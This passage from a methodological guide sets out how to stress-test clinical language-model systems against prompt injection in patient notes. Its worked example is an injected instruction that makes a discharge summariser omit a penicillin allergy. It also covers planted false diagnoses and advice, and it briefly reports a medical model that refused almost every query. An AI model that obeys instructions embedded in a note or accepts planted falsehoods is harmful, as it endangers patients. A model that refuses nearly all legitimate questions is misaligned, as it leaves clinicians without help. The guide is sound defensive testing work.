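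Matching is harder when a model rewrites a whole passage to include the trigger, because the rewriting itself could change the output. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci therefore had the model rephrase the passage neutrally first, kept that version as the control, and added the unsupported diagnosis to a copy of it. The allergy test avoids the problem by using a script to insert a complete sentence.

The third control contains a legitimate instruction, such as an order for the family doctor to repeat a blood test in two weeks. An injected instruction differs from a sham sentence in grammar as well as purpose, because it is a command. Commands might draw the model's attention or take space from other facts. If the allergy disappears as often with the blood-test order as with the trigger, the model is probably reacting to commands in general, and the tester has no evidence that it followed the injected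 instruction.

This control can also show that the model has read that part of the note. The output should mention the blood test, and if it does, a trigger that fails in the same place can't have failed because the software cut the text off. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a similar check, in which the added sentence pointed to the correct answer. All three of their models chose that answer more than 88% of the time, so they were clearly using the added sentences.

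Legitimate instructions can also expose a defence that ignores too much. A summariser that drops every command in a note will resist the attack but also lose the follow-up plan. Lee, Jang and Choi include harmless and borderline items alongside the attacks in MPIB, and a hospital test needs such items for the same reason.

### Inserting the text by script

Pasting 600 sentences by hand would introduce mistakes, and some would look like effects of the trigger. A script should make every version from the same stored copy of the clean note. It finds the chosen section, inserts the sentence and saves the result as a new file. If it can't find the section, or finds it twice, it should stop and report the note.

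To check the script's work, the tester can remove the inserted sentence from each finished note and compare the rest with the original, character by character. Any difference means that something else changed, perhaps a line break or an accented letter. The tester should also confirm that the complete note, including the allergy and the trigger, fits within the amount of text the model can read.

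Where the script makes random choices, such as which note gets which wording, it should start from a fixed number called a seed, so that anyone who reruns it on the same notes gets the same versions. Linzmayer and Elhadad's code can recreate all their inserted sentences from the public benchmark this way. This is especially useful for restricted notes, because other researchers with access can rebuild the set without anyone sending them patient text.

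### Checking the finished notes

Software can't judge whether a note still makes clinical sense, so a clinician should read at least a sample of each version. The clinician should check whether sham sentences and legitimate orders suit the patient. An instruction to software will look odd in any clinical note, so for triggered notes it's more useful to ask whether busy staff might paste in the paragraph without noticing the instruction.

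The clinician should also confirm that the correct answer is the same in every version. In the example, the patient must still have the allergy after each insertion. If a trigger included a claim that a specialist had ruled out the allergy, a model that omitted the allergy might be summarising the note faithfully. Such a trigger would be a planted statement, which needs its own rules.

In one such check, a clinician reviewed 24 of the insertions in Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's study and judged that only 14 were, as intended, possible diagnoses that the record didn't support. The script had searched each record for the diagnosis under its official title and some synonyms, but a doctor may have used another name or an abbreviation. Afrasyab had a model contradict one stated finding in each case, and clinicians accepted 24 of 25 in a spot check. It's probably easier to contradict a stated finding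 than to be sure that a record never mentions a diagnosis. So the tester should also look for the allergy under brand names and abbreviations, in case the note mentions it somewhere unexpected.

Researchers who use an existing test set also need to read it. Linzmayer and Elhadad estimated that 6.8% of their questions referred to an image that the benchmark's makers hadn't included.

It's worth having at least two reviewers who don't know what result the tester hopes for. When three physicians rated model answers for Afrasyab, one called 5.8% of the answers unsafe in one set and 87.8% unsafe in a later set. That physician also gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers, and Afrasyab excluded the later set of ratings. The problem would have been much harder to spot with a single reviewer.

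Finally, the tester removes duplicates. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci deleted exact copies of notes but kept paragraphs that staff had copied from one note to another, because real records contain them. That seems right for notes within one patient's record. When notes from two different patients are nearly the same, the second adds little information, and it's better to replace one of them.

### Keeping only the triggers that worked

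Testers often try many triggers and keep those that fooled a model, which can greatly inflate the attack success rate. Suppose a tester writes 100 triggers, each with a 20% chance of working on any run, and tries each once. About 20 will work. If the tester keeps those and reports results from the same runs, the success rate is 100%, but in new runs it would be about 20%. Real triggers differ in strength, so the ones kept would usually do better than that in new runs, but still worse than in the runs used to select them.

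Giving an attack many tries and counting any success has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any attack technique. They took 50 responses to each request, with the randomness set high, and counted the request as successful if the model complied at least once. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one response each.

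Feier and colleagues drew the 690 scenarios they used at random from the 1,500 rather than selecting them by success. The sample fairly represents what the writers produced, but perhaps not what a determined attacker would use. An attacker with access to a similar model could try many wordings and keep the best, so a tester may reasonably want to know how well the best one works. The tester should then select it using the notes kept for adjustments and report how many wordings they tried. Selection can also bias comparisons between models, because triggers chosen because they worked on one model will tend to make that model look worse than the others.

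In the example, the tester sets aside 40 extra discharge summaries for trying out the script, the failure rule and the standing instructions. The tester may correct an unclear wording at this stage but doesn't drop one for failing to fool the model, so all four wordings go into the main test.

### The manifest

A manifest is a file with one row for each version of each note, recording the version's source and how the tester made it. Afrasyab's manifests included the item's identifier and dataset, a hash of the source text, the type of change and, where available, the correct diagnosis. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one letter almost certainly produces a different code. Other people can compare hashes to check that they have exactly the same source text without seeing the tester's copy.

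| Field | Entry for the allergy test |
|---|---|
| Source identifier | Collection and release, patient number, note number |
| Text hash | One for the clean note and one for the finished version |
| Version | Clean, sham, legitimate instruction or triggered |
| Trigger type | Injected instruction, with the number of the wording |
| Position | Section, and the character at which the insertion starts |
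| Expected output | The allergy that the output should mention |
| Script version | Version of the code, and the random seed |
| Review | Who checked the note, and the outcome |

The wording itself stays in the separate file of triggers.

A second file should have one row for each output, with the full text, the exact model, its settings, the date and the run number. Dates matter most for commercial models, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Linzmayer and Elhadad recorded when they queried theirs for this reason. If researchers save only the final success rates, nobody can recalculate them under another rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier researchers hadn't saved enough detail for a reanalysis.

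### The complete allergy test

Each of the 200 discharge summaries goes through the model five times.

| Run | What the model reads | What the run is for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The original note | Shows how often the model omits the allergy anyway |
| Clean again | The same note | Rules out random variation |
| Sham | The note with a harmless sentence | Rules out the effect of inserting any text |
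| Legitimate instruction | The note with a follow-up order | Rules out a reaction to commands in general |
| Triggered | The note with the injected instruction | Shows how often the allergy is missing under attack |

That makes 800 different texts and 1,000 outputs. All three insertions for a given note are in the same place and about the same length.

Two hundred notes are enough for a reasonably precise overall result. In *LongPIBench*, 100 documents per task gave each success rate a margin of error of up to 9.6 percentage points. By the same method, the margin is up to about 7 points for 200 notes and about 13 for the 50 notes that share a wording. The tester can detect a very large difference between wordings but can't reliably rank those with similar success rates. Rates for smaller groups are even less precise. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which tests attacks on a medical AI agent,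 divides 40 attack scenarios among four goals, two of which have only five scenarios each. One more success among five scenarios raises the rate by 20 points.

The five runs also don't show how reliably the model treats any single note. When Afrasyab repeated a set of answers five times each at a fairly high randomness setting, all five got the same safety label in only 68% of cases, although the average effect was stable. The allergy test is likewise meant to measure rates over 200 notes, so a tester who wanted to claim that a particular letter is vulnerable would have to run that letter many more times.

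The tester runs the 1,000 jobs in random order and starts a new session for each. If all the clean notes ran on Monday and all the triggered ones on Friday, the effects of a software update on Wednesday could look like a successful attack.

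## Planting false clinical statements in notes

An injected instruction is out of place in any patient's note, but a planted statement is an attack only if it's false, and the same sentence can be false for one patient and true for another. The tester therefore has to know that the statement is false for this patient, and a careful reader has to be able to find that out. Otherwise, a system that accepts the statement hasn't made an avoidable mistake.

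A tester can be more confident that a planted statement is false if the rest of the note contradicts it, if any doctor would know it to be wrong, or if it names a disease or test that doesn't exist. Searching the record and finding no mention of it isn't enough, as Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's insertions showed.

### Errors that the note itself contradicts

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains exactly one error. Each error is one of five types: a wrong diagnosis, a wrong next step in managing the patient, a wrong treatment, a wrong drug, or the wrong microbe as the cause of an infection.

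Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the case description. For a newborn with an injured collarbone, for example, the right answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to its shirt while the bone heals. A version with an error would give one of the exam's other options, such as surgery.

The other 488 are real notes from University of Washington hospitals that summarise patients' conditions and explain their treatment. Four medical students put errors into 244 of them. Software first marked the medical terms in each note. A student then replaced one of these terms, or another phrase, with something similar but wrong. The students could invent the replacement or take it from suggestions that drew on a standard medical vocabulary and a language model. Each error had to contradict at least two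 other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it in writing.

One contradiction may not be enough to show which statement is false. In the letter about the woman with pneumonia, the planted statement that she bled badly on her blood thinner conflicts with the medication list, but the list may be out of date, so a reader can't tell which is wrong. If the letter also records that she took the drug throughout her stay without any bleeding, the planted statement is much easier to identify as the false one. Requiring two contradictions also protects against the tester's own mistakes, since a tester is less likely to misread two passages than one. This protection is weaker if staff copied one passage from the other.

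The rule excludes many ordinary errors. A note may mention an allergy or a dose only once, so changing it wouldn't contradict anything else in the note. An omission can't contradict anything either. And if staff have copied a wrong diagnosis into every part of a record, nothing in the record contradicts it.

It also excludes the statements that a competent attacker would choose. Someone at a referring clinic can invent an event from before the patient came to the hospital, and the hospital may have no other account of it. A system's score on the University of Washington notes therefore probably overstates how often it would detect a well-chosen falsehood.

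Testers can still study some of these errors if they have evidence from outside the note. For example, they could change a lab value that appears only once in the note and confirm the true value in the hospital's lab records. But it would be unfair to penalize a system that reads only the note for missing that error.

### How often readers find the errors

Ben Abacha and colleagues asked two doctors to judge 569 of MEDEC's 925 test notes without knowing which contained errors. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill later ran several models on all 925 notes (*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, 2026). The percentages below show how often each doctor or model correctly judged whether a note contained an error.

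| Reader | Exam-based notes | Real notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Grok 4 | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 with a rewritten prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

About 51% of the test notes contain an error, so a model that flagged every note would score about 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly higher. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

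The doctors were wrong about nearly a quarter of the real notes, even though each planted error contradicted two other passages. Some of these apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments, because an unaltered note can contain its own error. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a US survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported finding a mistake. It's therefore worth having a clinician check both the planted errors and the clean notes for existing ones.

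The last row of the table shows how much the prompt matters. Myles and colleagues started with the prompt that Ben Abacha and colleagues had published, then used a program in which a model reviews wrong answers and rewrites the prompt to prevent them. The program used only exam-based notes, yet GPT-5's accuracy on real notes rose by 15 percentage points. A detection score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and testers should publish both.

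Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the original prompt, a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, wrongly flagged 76% of the correct exam-based notes. The best rewritten prompt told the model to accept reasonable variations in practice and correct only clear errors. In a trigger test, a model that flags almost every note will also flag most planted statements, so a tester who ran only triggered notes would think it was excellent at finding them.

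Matched pairs make such a model easy to spot. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests models on notes with errors and their correct counterparts. The model judges each note separately, and the researchers then pair its answers to see whether it can tell the two versions apart. One test set, the Japanese MedRECT, has 190 notes with errors but only 105 different clean notes to pair them with, so its results aren't fully independent.

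MEDEC's real notes are poorly suited to this comparison because the students altered one half of them and left the other half unchanged. If a model flags more notes in the altered half, the planted errors are the likely reason, but the two halves also describe different patients, which could explain some of the difference.

Later collections cover more kinds of error. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes ten types, such as misread lab results and wrong anatomy. It contains 1,024 English, 1,000 Chinese and 482 Arabic texts, according to *MedGuards* (2026), a paper on a system for correcting medical errors. Ma and colleagues used language models to turn exam questions into notes, and two clinicians reviewed all the notes.

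Reviewers found that 7.5% of the items in the English test set had the wrong label. Most of these labels confused "management" with "treatment", which doesn't affect whether the note contains an error. Reviewers also found problems in about 12% of the Arabic items, including outdated procedures. These problems are more serious for a trigger test, because a model might be right to flag a supposedly correct note.

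### False advice in discharge summaries

In a study for *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) planted advice that was wrong on general medical grounds, so the rest of the note didn't have to contradict it. Two physicians took real MIMIC discharge summaries and added one fabricated recommendation to the advice section of each. One recommended cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an account of the study, others told patients to avoid citrus before lab tests or to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The study also used 140 pieces of misinformation from online forums and 300 short invented cases containing false claims.

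Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers work, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. A commentary carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. The larger figures are probably right. Mount Sinai's announcement has a slightly different title for the paper, so it may describe an earlier draft.

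The researchers asked each model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. They presented every case once in neutral wording and ten more times in wording based on a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority, and counted how often the model accepted the false claim.

With the neutral wording, the models accepted nearly a third of the false claims overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they accepted 46.1% of those in the discharge summaries and 8.9% of those in the forum posts. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of false claims overall, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a much smaller model, accepted more than 60%.

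Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge summaries and forum posts only weakly supports this, because the two sources contained different claims. A model's training data may include many articles debunking a popular myth and none about the citrus advice. Acceptance was also low for the invented cases, which physicians had written, so clinical style can't be the whole explanation. Length may also contribute, since a single false sentence is probably harder to find in a full discharge summary. To separate these causes, a tester would have to put the same false claim into a long note, a short case and a forum post.

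The ten fallacies allow a cleaner comparison because the claim stays the same and only the wording around it changes. When Omar and colleagues added that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell to about one in eight, perhaps because the models associate that kind of argument with myths. Acceptance rose when the researchers added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, or that ignoring it could have serious consequences. The effect of authority fits Linzmayer and Elhadad's results for misleading sentences that cited a guideline. But Omar and colleagues put these arguments in the prompt, which an attacker who can write only in the note doesn't control. A hospital would have to test whether they also work inside a note.

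According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, all of the prompts contained misinformation. A model that called every statement false would therefore have had a perfect acceptance rate of 0%. Dennstädt reports that one medical model, MediPhi, had a rate of 0% because it refused to answer almost every time. A stress test that uses these notes should also include the original discharge summaries and count refusals separately.

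### Diseases and tests that don't exist

Using a made-up term leaves little doubt that a statement is false. In an earlier study (*Communications Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to six models, first with no special guidance and then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

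Without the warning, the models failed in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). The warning reduced the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. Lowering the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary made no real difference.

The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it endorsed the fake term, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. The share of answers in which a model invented details about the term therefore can't be higher than the published figures and is probably lower. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, warned that the term might be wrong or didn't mention it. A model could therefore pass without detecting the fake term, for example because it had no reason to mention it.

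Made-up terms are easy to produce and nobody has to argue about whether they're false, although the tester should search for each one to make sure it isn't an obscure real term. They are less useful for predicting the effect of a real attack, because an attacker would usually write about a real drug or disease, and a doctor would look up an unknown syndrome. A model might also reasonably treat an unfamiliar word in a clinical note as a local abbreviation or a recent discovery.

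A warning that the information may be wrong might also lead the model to flag true statements as doubtful. To check for this, the tester should run the clean notes with and without the warning and count how many correct statements the model flags each time. If the count is much higher with the warning, the warning has only replaced missed errors with false alarms.

### When repeating a false statement is a failure

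Repeating a planted statement in a summary doesn't show that a model was fooled, because a summary is supposed to report what the note says. If the letter says that the woman bled badly on her blood thinner, a summary that includes the bleed is faithful to the letter. A summariser that dropped the bleed without saying so would be making a clinical judgement that nobody had asked for, and it might also drop a surprising statement that was true.

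Whether repetition is a failure depends on the task. The table assumes that two other passages in the letter contradict the bleed.

| Task | The output states the bleed as fact | The output leaves the bleed out | The output reports the bleed and the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condense the letter without judging its contents | Faithful | Omission | More than the task required |
| Condense the letter and point out contradictions | Failure | Failure | Success |
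| Advise whether she should keep taking the drug | Failure if the advice relies on the bleed | The advice may be safe, but nobody learns of the false statement | Success |

A tester could run one model on one set of notes and report either a very high failure rate or almost no failures, depending on which row they chose. The tester should therefore use the hospital's actual instructions. Adding "check for errors" only for the test would make the system look safer than it is, while counting every repetition as a failure would overstate how easily false statements mislead a system whose only task is to condense.

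GPT-4o's results in the two studies by Omar and colleagues suggest how large the effect of the task might be. It accepted 10.6% of false claims when the researchers asked it to look for them. With the made-up terms, it failed in 53% of cases without the warning and 23% with it. The two studies used different false statements, so the gap between them may not be due to the task alone. The drop from 53% to 23% is better evidence of the task's effect because only the warning changed.

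The objection about faithful repetition doesn't apply to the *Lancet Digital Health* study, since a model that accepts false advice after being asked to find false information has clearly failed. A summariser could certainly include a false statement as a valid fact, as Dennstädt worries, but the study's 46.1% doesn't estimate how often this would happen, because its models were asked to look for false information.

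For a summariser, it helps to record whether the output attributes the false statement to its source, as in "the referring clinic reports a serious bleed", or presents it as fact, as in "she had a serious bleed". Changing a "possible" diagnosis in the note to a definite one is an error even if the task is only to condense. The clearest sign that a model has treated the statement as true is that it adds something that would make sense only if it were, such as recommending a different drug because of the bleed. The judge assesses separately how much harm each version could do.

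The tester can also give the same note to the same model in a new session and ask whether any statements in it conflict. The tester should ask the same question about the clean note, to see how often the model reports conflicts that aren't there. If the model finds the false bleed when asked but repeats it in the summary, it can evidently detect the conflict, so the hospital could try telling the summariser to report contradictions. If the model misses the bleed even when asked, a new instruction is less likely to be enough, and the hospital may need a better model or a person to compare the summary with the rest of the record.

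## Measuring whether the trigger changed the output

A test produces several outputs for each patient, one for each version of the note. Some will differ even if the trigger did nothing, so the tester has to measure the differences and work out whether the trigger made them larger. The best measure depends on whether the system returns a number or writes text.

### When the system returns a number

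A classifier that predicts death in hospital gives each note a probability, and staff may get an alert when that probability passes a threshold. A label flip occurs when the probabilities for two versions of a note fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Flips are easy to count and close to what staff experience, but they don't measure the size of the change. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.45 isn't a flip, even though a smaller rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is.

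The probability shift avoids this problem. It is the probability on the triggered note minus the probability on the clean one, and its sign shows whether the estimated risk went up or down.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all the possible outcomes at once. For each outcome, the tester divides the triggered probability by the clean one, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies it by the triggered probability. The sum is the divergence, in units called nats. Suppose a trigger moves the risk of death from 0.10 to 0.60, so that the chance of survival falls from 0.90 to 0.40:

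KL(triggered‖clean) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) = 1.075 − 0.324 ≈ 0.75 nats

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The order matters, since KL(clean‖triggered) is only 0.55 here. KL(triggered‖clean) becomes infinite if an outcome's clean probability is exactly zero but its triggered probability isn't, which can happen when software rounds a very small number to zero.

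Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence doesn't have these problems. The tester averages the two sets of probabilities, which here gives 0.35 for death and 0.65 for survival. The JS divergence is the mean of the two KL divergences from that average, (0.129 + 0.168)/2, or about 0.15 nats. It is the same whichever set comes first and can't exceed 0.69 nats. Some programs report the same result in bits (0.21) or return the square root of the value in nats (0.39).

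| Risk of death, clean to triggered | Flip at 0.5 | Shift | KL(triggered‖clean) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.60 | Yes | +0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 to 0.10 | Yes | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 to 0.45 | No | +0.35 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Yes | +0.10 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

JS divergence is the same for a rise from 0.10 to 0.60 as for a fall from 0.60 to 0.10, although the rise causes a false alarm and the fall could hide a dying patient. When there are only two possible outcomes, the probability shift and the flips are clearer measures to report. JS divergence is more useful when a classifier chooses among many categories, such as billing codes, because no single shift describes the change.

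JS divergence can also reveal a trigger that raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others, even if those shifts average out to zero. But JS divergence is never negative, so harmless edits also produce a positive average. The tester should therefore also calculate it between the outputs for the clean and sham notes, and check whether the divergence between the clean and triggered notes is larger.

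Some testers use a language model as a classifier by asking it a yes-or-no question and reading the probability it assigns to "yes". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such probabilities vary between identical runs, negligibly near 0 and 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. A small shift for a patient at moderate risk may therefore be noise.

### When the system writes text

The most direct way to measure a change in a summary is to check one named fact. In the allergy test, a program can search each output for the drug's name, its brand names and its drug class. A person should then read the outputs without a match and any with words like "no" or "denies" near the match, because "no penicillin allergy" would match even though it gets the fact wrong.

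This measure ignores harmless changes in wording, which are very common. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran multiple-choice questions ten times on five models, with the randomness setting at zero. On one task, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 95% of the questions, but its wording varied between runs on every question.

A named-fact check finds only what the tester thought to look for. If the trigger also makes the summariser leave out a kidney test, the allergy check won't show it. The tester can cover more by listing the important findings in each clean note before seeing any outputs, then counting how many each summary leaves out.

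Making such lists by hand is slow. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with a model trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician's own summary would cover. To check a new summary, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and asks a language model whether the summary covers each one. The ranking model learned from the part of the discharge summary that describes the course of the hospital stay, so it may rank an allergy too low to be checked if clinicians usually record allergies in another part.

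Lin and colleagues also show how many findings a summary can omit without an attack. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions in each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summaries averaged 5.6 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed as meaningful. A tester who sees five findings missing from a triggered output therefore can't attribute them to the trigger without checking the sham output.

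Embedding distance requires no list. An embedding is a long series of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Testers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity. They treat each embedding as an arrow in space, multiply the matching numbers, add up the results and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and the distance is 1 minus the score.

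A simplified version shows what can go wrong. It gives each word in a text a count instead of using a trained model. Suppose the sham output is "Penicillin allergy. Take apixaban twice daily. Repeat kidney test in ten days." (Apixaban is a blood thinner.)

| Triggered output | Distance from the sham output | Allergy mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| "Allergic to penicillin. Apixaban morning and evening. Check renal function again after ten days." | 0.69 | Yes |
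| "Take apixaban twice daily. Repeat kidney test in ten days." | 0.09 | No |

The harmless rewording is almost eight times as far away as the dangerous omission. In a 300-word summary, removing two words that each appear once would give a distance of about 0.003 or less. A trained embedding would put the reworded text much closer, because it represents "renal" and "kidney" similarly. But it also represents the whole summary as one list of numbers, which a missing allergy may hardly change.

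Some ways of preparing the text make this worse. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed filler words such as "an" and "the" before comparing diagnostic answers in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. Some standard lists of filler words also include "no" and "not", and removing those could make "no allergy" and "allergy" identical, so a tester should check the list before using it.

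*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a statistical test for embedding distances. The tester generates several outputs from each of two versions of a note, then computes the similarities between outputs from the same version and between outputs from different versions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities measures the effect of the change.

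To find out whether chance could explain the result, the tester pools the outputs, randomly divides them into two new groups and recalculates the divergence, repeating this many times. If the trigger had no effect, it shouldn't matter which output came from which version. The p-value is the probability of a divergence at least as large as the real one if the trigger had no effect. If 4 of 999 random divisions give a divergence that large, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

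A low p-value here shows that the outputs changed, but not that the allergy disappeared. The test detects only differences that affect the similarity scores, so a high p-value doesn't rule out a change. For an attack with a specific aim, the main measure should therefore be what happened to the named fact. Lost findings and embedding distance are better for spotting side effects that someone should review.

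### How much outputs vary without an attack

Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at zero randomness. All 1,000 were identical when the company used software whose calculations don't depend on which other requests the computer is processing.

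Atil and colleagues similarly got identical results from a small Llama model on their own computers after turning off the usual speed optimisations. A tester with a local model may therefore be able to remove this source of noise. But if the hospital's system will run with those optimisations, the tester should also take measurements with them on.

Similar averages can hide changes in individual results. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports three identical runs that classified 408 items from patient cases. The overall scores were similar, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of the items. If a summariser omits an allergy from 12 clean notes on one run and 14 on the next, many of the 14 may not be among the first 12.

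A judge model adds noise of its own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models changed their verdicts on repeated trials 2.8% and 7.9% of the time, even with randomness set to zero.

Repeated runs don't show how a system reacts to harmless changes in the note. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how physicians and models judged whether a patient could stay at home, should see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the case in a more colourful or uncertain tone. To exclude rewrites that had changed the medical facts, they also did a separate analysis of the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

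None of those changes was an attack, and the researchers had already reduced random variation by taking each model's majority answer over three runs. The models are fairly old, and rewriting a whole case is a bigger change than adding a sentence, so these figures can't replace results from the tester's own sham notes.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently across runs, from data noise, which comes from which questions are in the set. Averaging repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, so a hundred runs of one letter would reveal a lot about how the model handles that letter but very little about how it handles the next patient's.

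Comparing results on the same questions also makes smaller differences detectable. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant in a conventional test. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The same reasoning applies to one model given two versions of a note.

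### Results of the allergy test

Here are invented results for the allergy test on 200 discharge summaries.

| Run | Outputs that omit the allergy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 6% |
| Clean again | 14 | 7% |
| Sham | 16 | 8% |
| Legitimate instruction | 20 | 10% |
| Triggered | 70 | 35% |

The attack success rate is 35%. Subtracting the 8% on sham notes gives a net effect of 27 percentage points. The legitimate instruction led to slightly more omissions than the sham sentence, perhaps by chance or perhaps because commands of any kind cause a few. Compared with the legitimate instruction, the trigger still raises the omission rate by 25 percentage points.

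The totals don't show whether the same notes failed each time, so the tester also compares the sham and triggered results for each note.

| | Triggered output omits the allergy | Triggered output mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Sham output omits the allergy | 6 | 10 |
| Sham output mentions it | 64 | 120 |

In 126 notes the result was the same for both versions. The other 74 are discordant pairs, in which the summariser omitted the allergy from only one of the two outputs. The allergy was missing from the triggered output in 64 of these pairs and from the sham output in 10. Since the summariser sometimes omitted the allergy without the trigger, some of the 64 omissions were probably due to chance rather than the trigger.

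McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the trigger made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version calculates the probability that 74 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 64 to 10, in either direction. That probability is less than one in 10 billion, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Suppose 7 notes failed in both the first clean run and the sham run, so 5 failed only in the clean run and 9 only in the sham run. If the sham sentence had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur in about 42% of tests. The tester would have no good evidence that the sham sentence caused omissions, although it might still have a small effect.

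When there are many discordant pairs, software often approximates the p-value instead of calculating it exactly. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on medical imaging, switched to the approximation at 25 discordant pairs. The choice can matter when the p-value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), comparing two models gave an approximate p-value of 0.049 and an exact one of 0.054. The tester should choose the test before seeing the results.

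A p-value doesn't show how large the effect is, so the tester should also give a confidence interval. The standard error of the net effect, which measures its uncertainty, is √[74 − (64 − 10)²/200] / 200, or 3.85 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7.5 points on each side, so the 95% interval is about 19 to 35 points.

For smaller tests, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary note to each of the two discordant groups before a similar calculation. In the allergy test it gives 19 to 34 points, so the choice of interval makes almost no difference there, but it could matter more for a wording that appears in only 50 notes.

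Comparing pairs usually makes an estimate more precise because a hard note is hard in every version. Kotawala found that on one public leaderboard, pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by more than half. But pairing adds very little in the allergy test. If sham and triggered omissions were unrelated, about 5.6 notes would be expected to fail in both versions, and 6 did. So the notes whose summaries omitted the allergy without an attack weren't noticeably more vulnerable to the trigger.

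### Several notes per patient and several triggers

The calculations above assume that each result is independent, which is reasonable when every note comes from a different patient. If some patients have several notes, the tester can resample by patient. A program draws patients at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original test, so a patient may appear more than once or not at all. Each time the program draws a patient, it includes every version of all their notes. It then calculates the net effect and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

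Drawing individual notes instead would usually make the interval too narrow. Suppose the 200 notes came from 50 patients with four notes each, and the effects on notes from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5. The 200 notes would provide about as much information as 80 independent notes, and the margin of error would grow from 7.5 points to about 12.

Resampling works poorly with few patients, so a tester who has only a few needs more. In Arawjo's simulations, intervals from ordinary resampling were too narrow in almost every case with fewer than 100 items. With paired yes-or-no results, even 100 items weren't enough. Those simulations didn't involve patients with several notes, but resampling 10 patients is unlikely to work better than resampling 10 independent notes.

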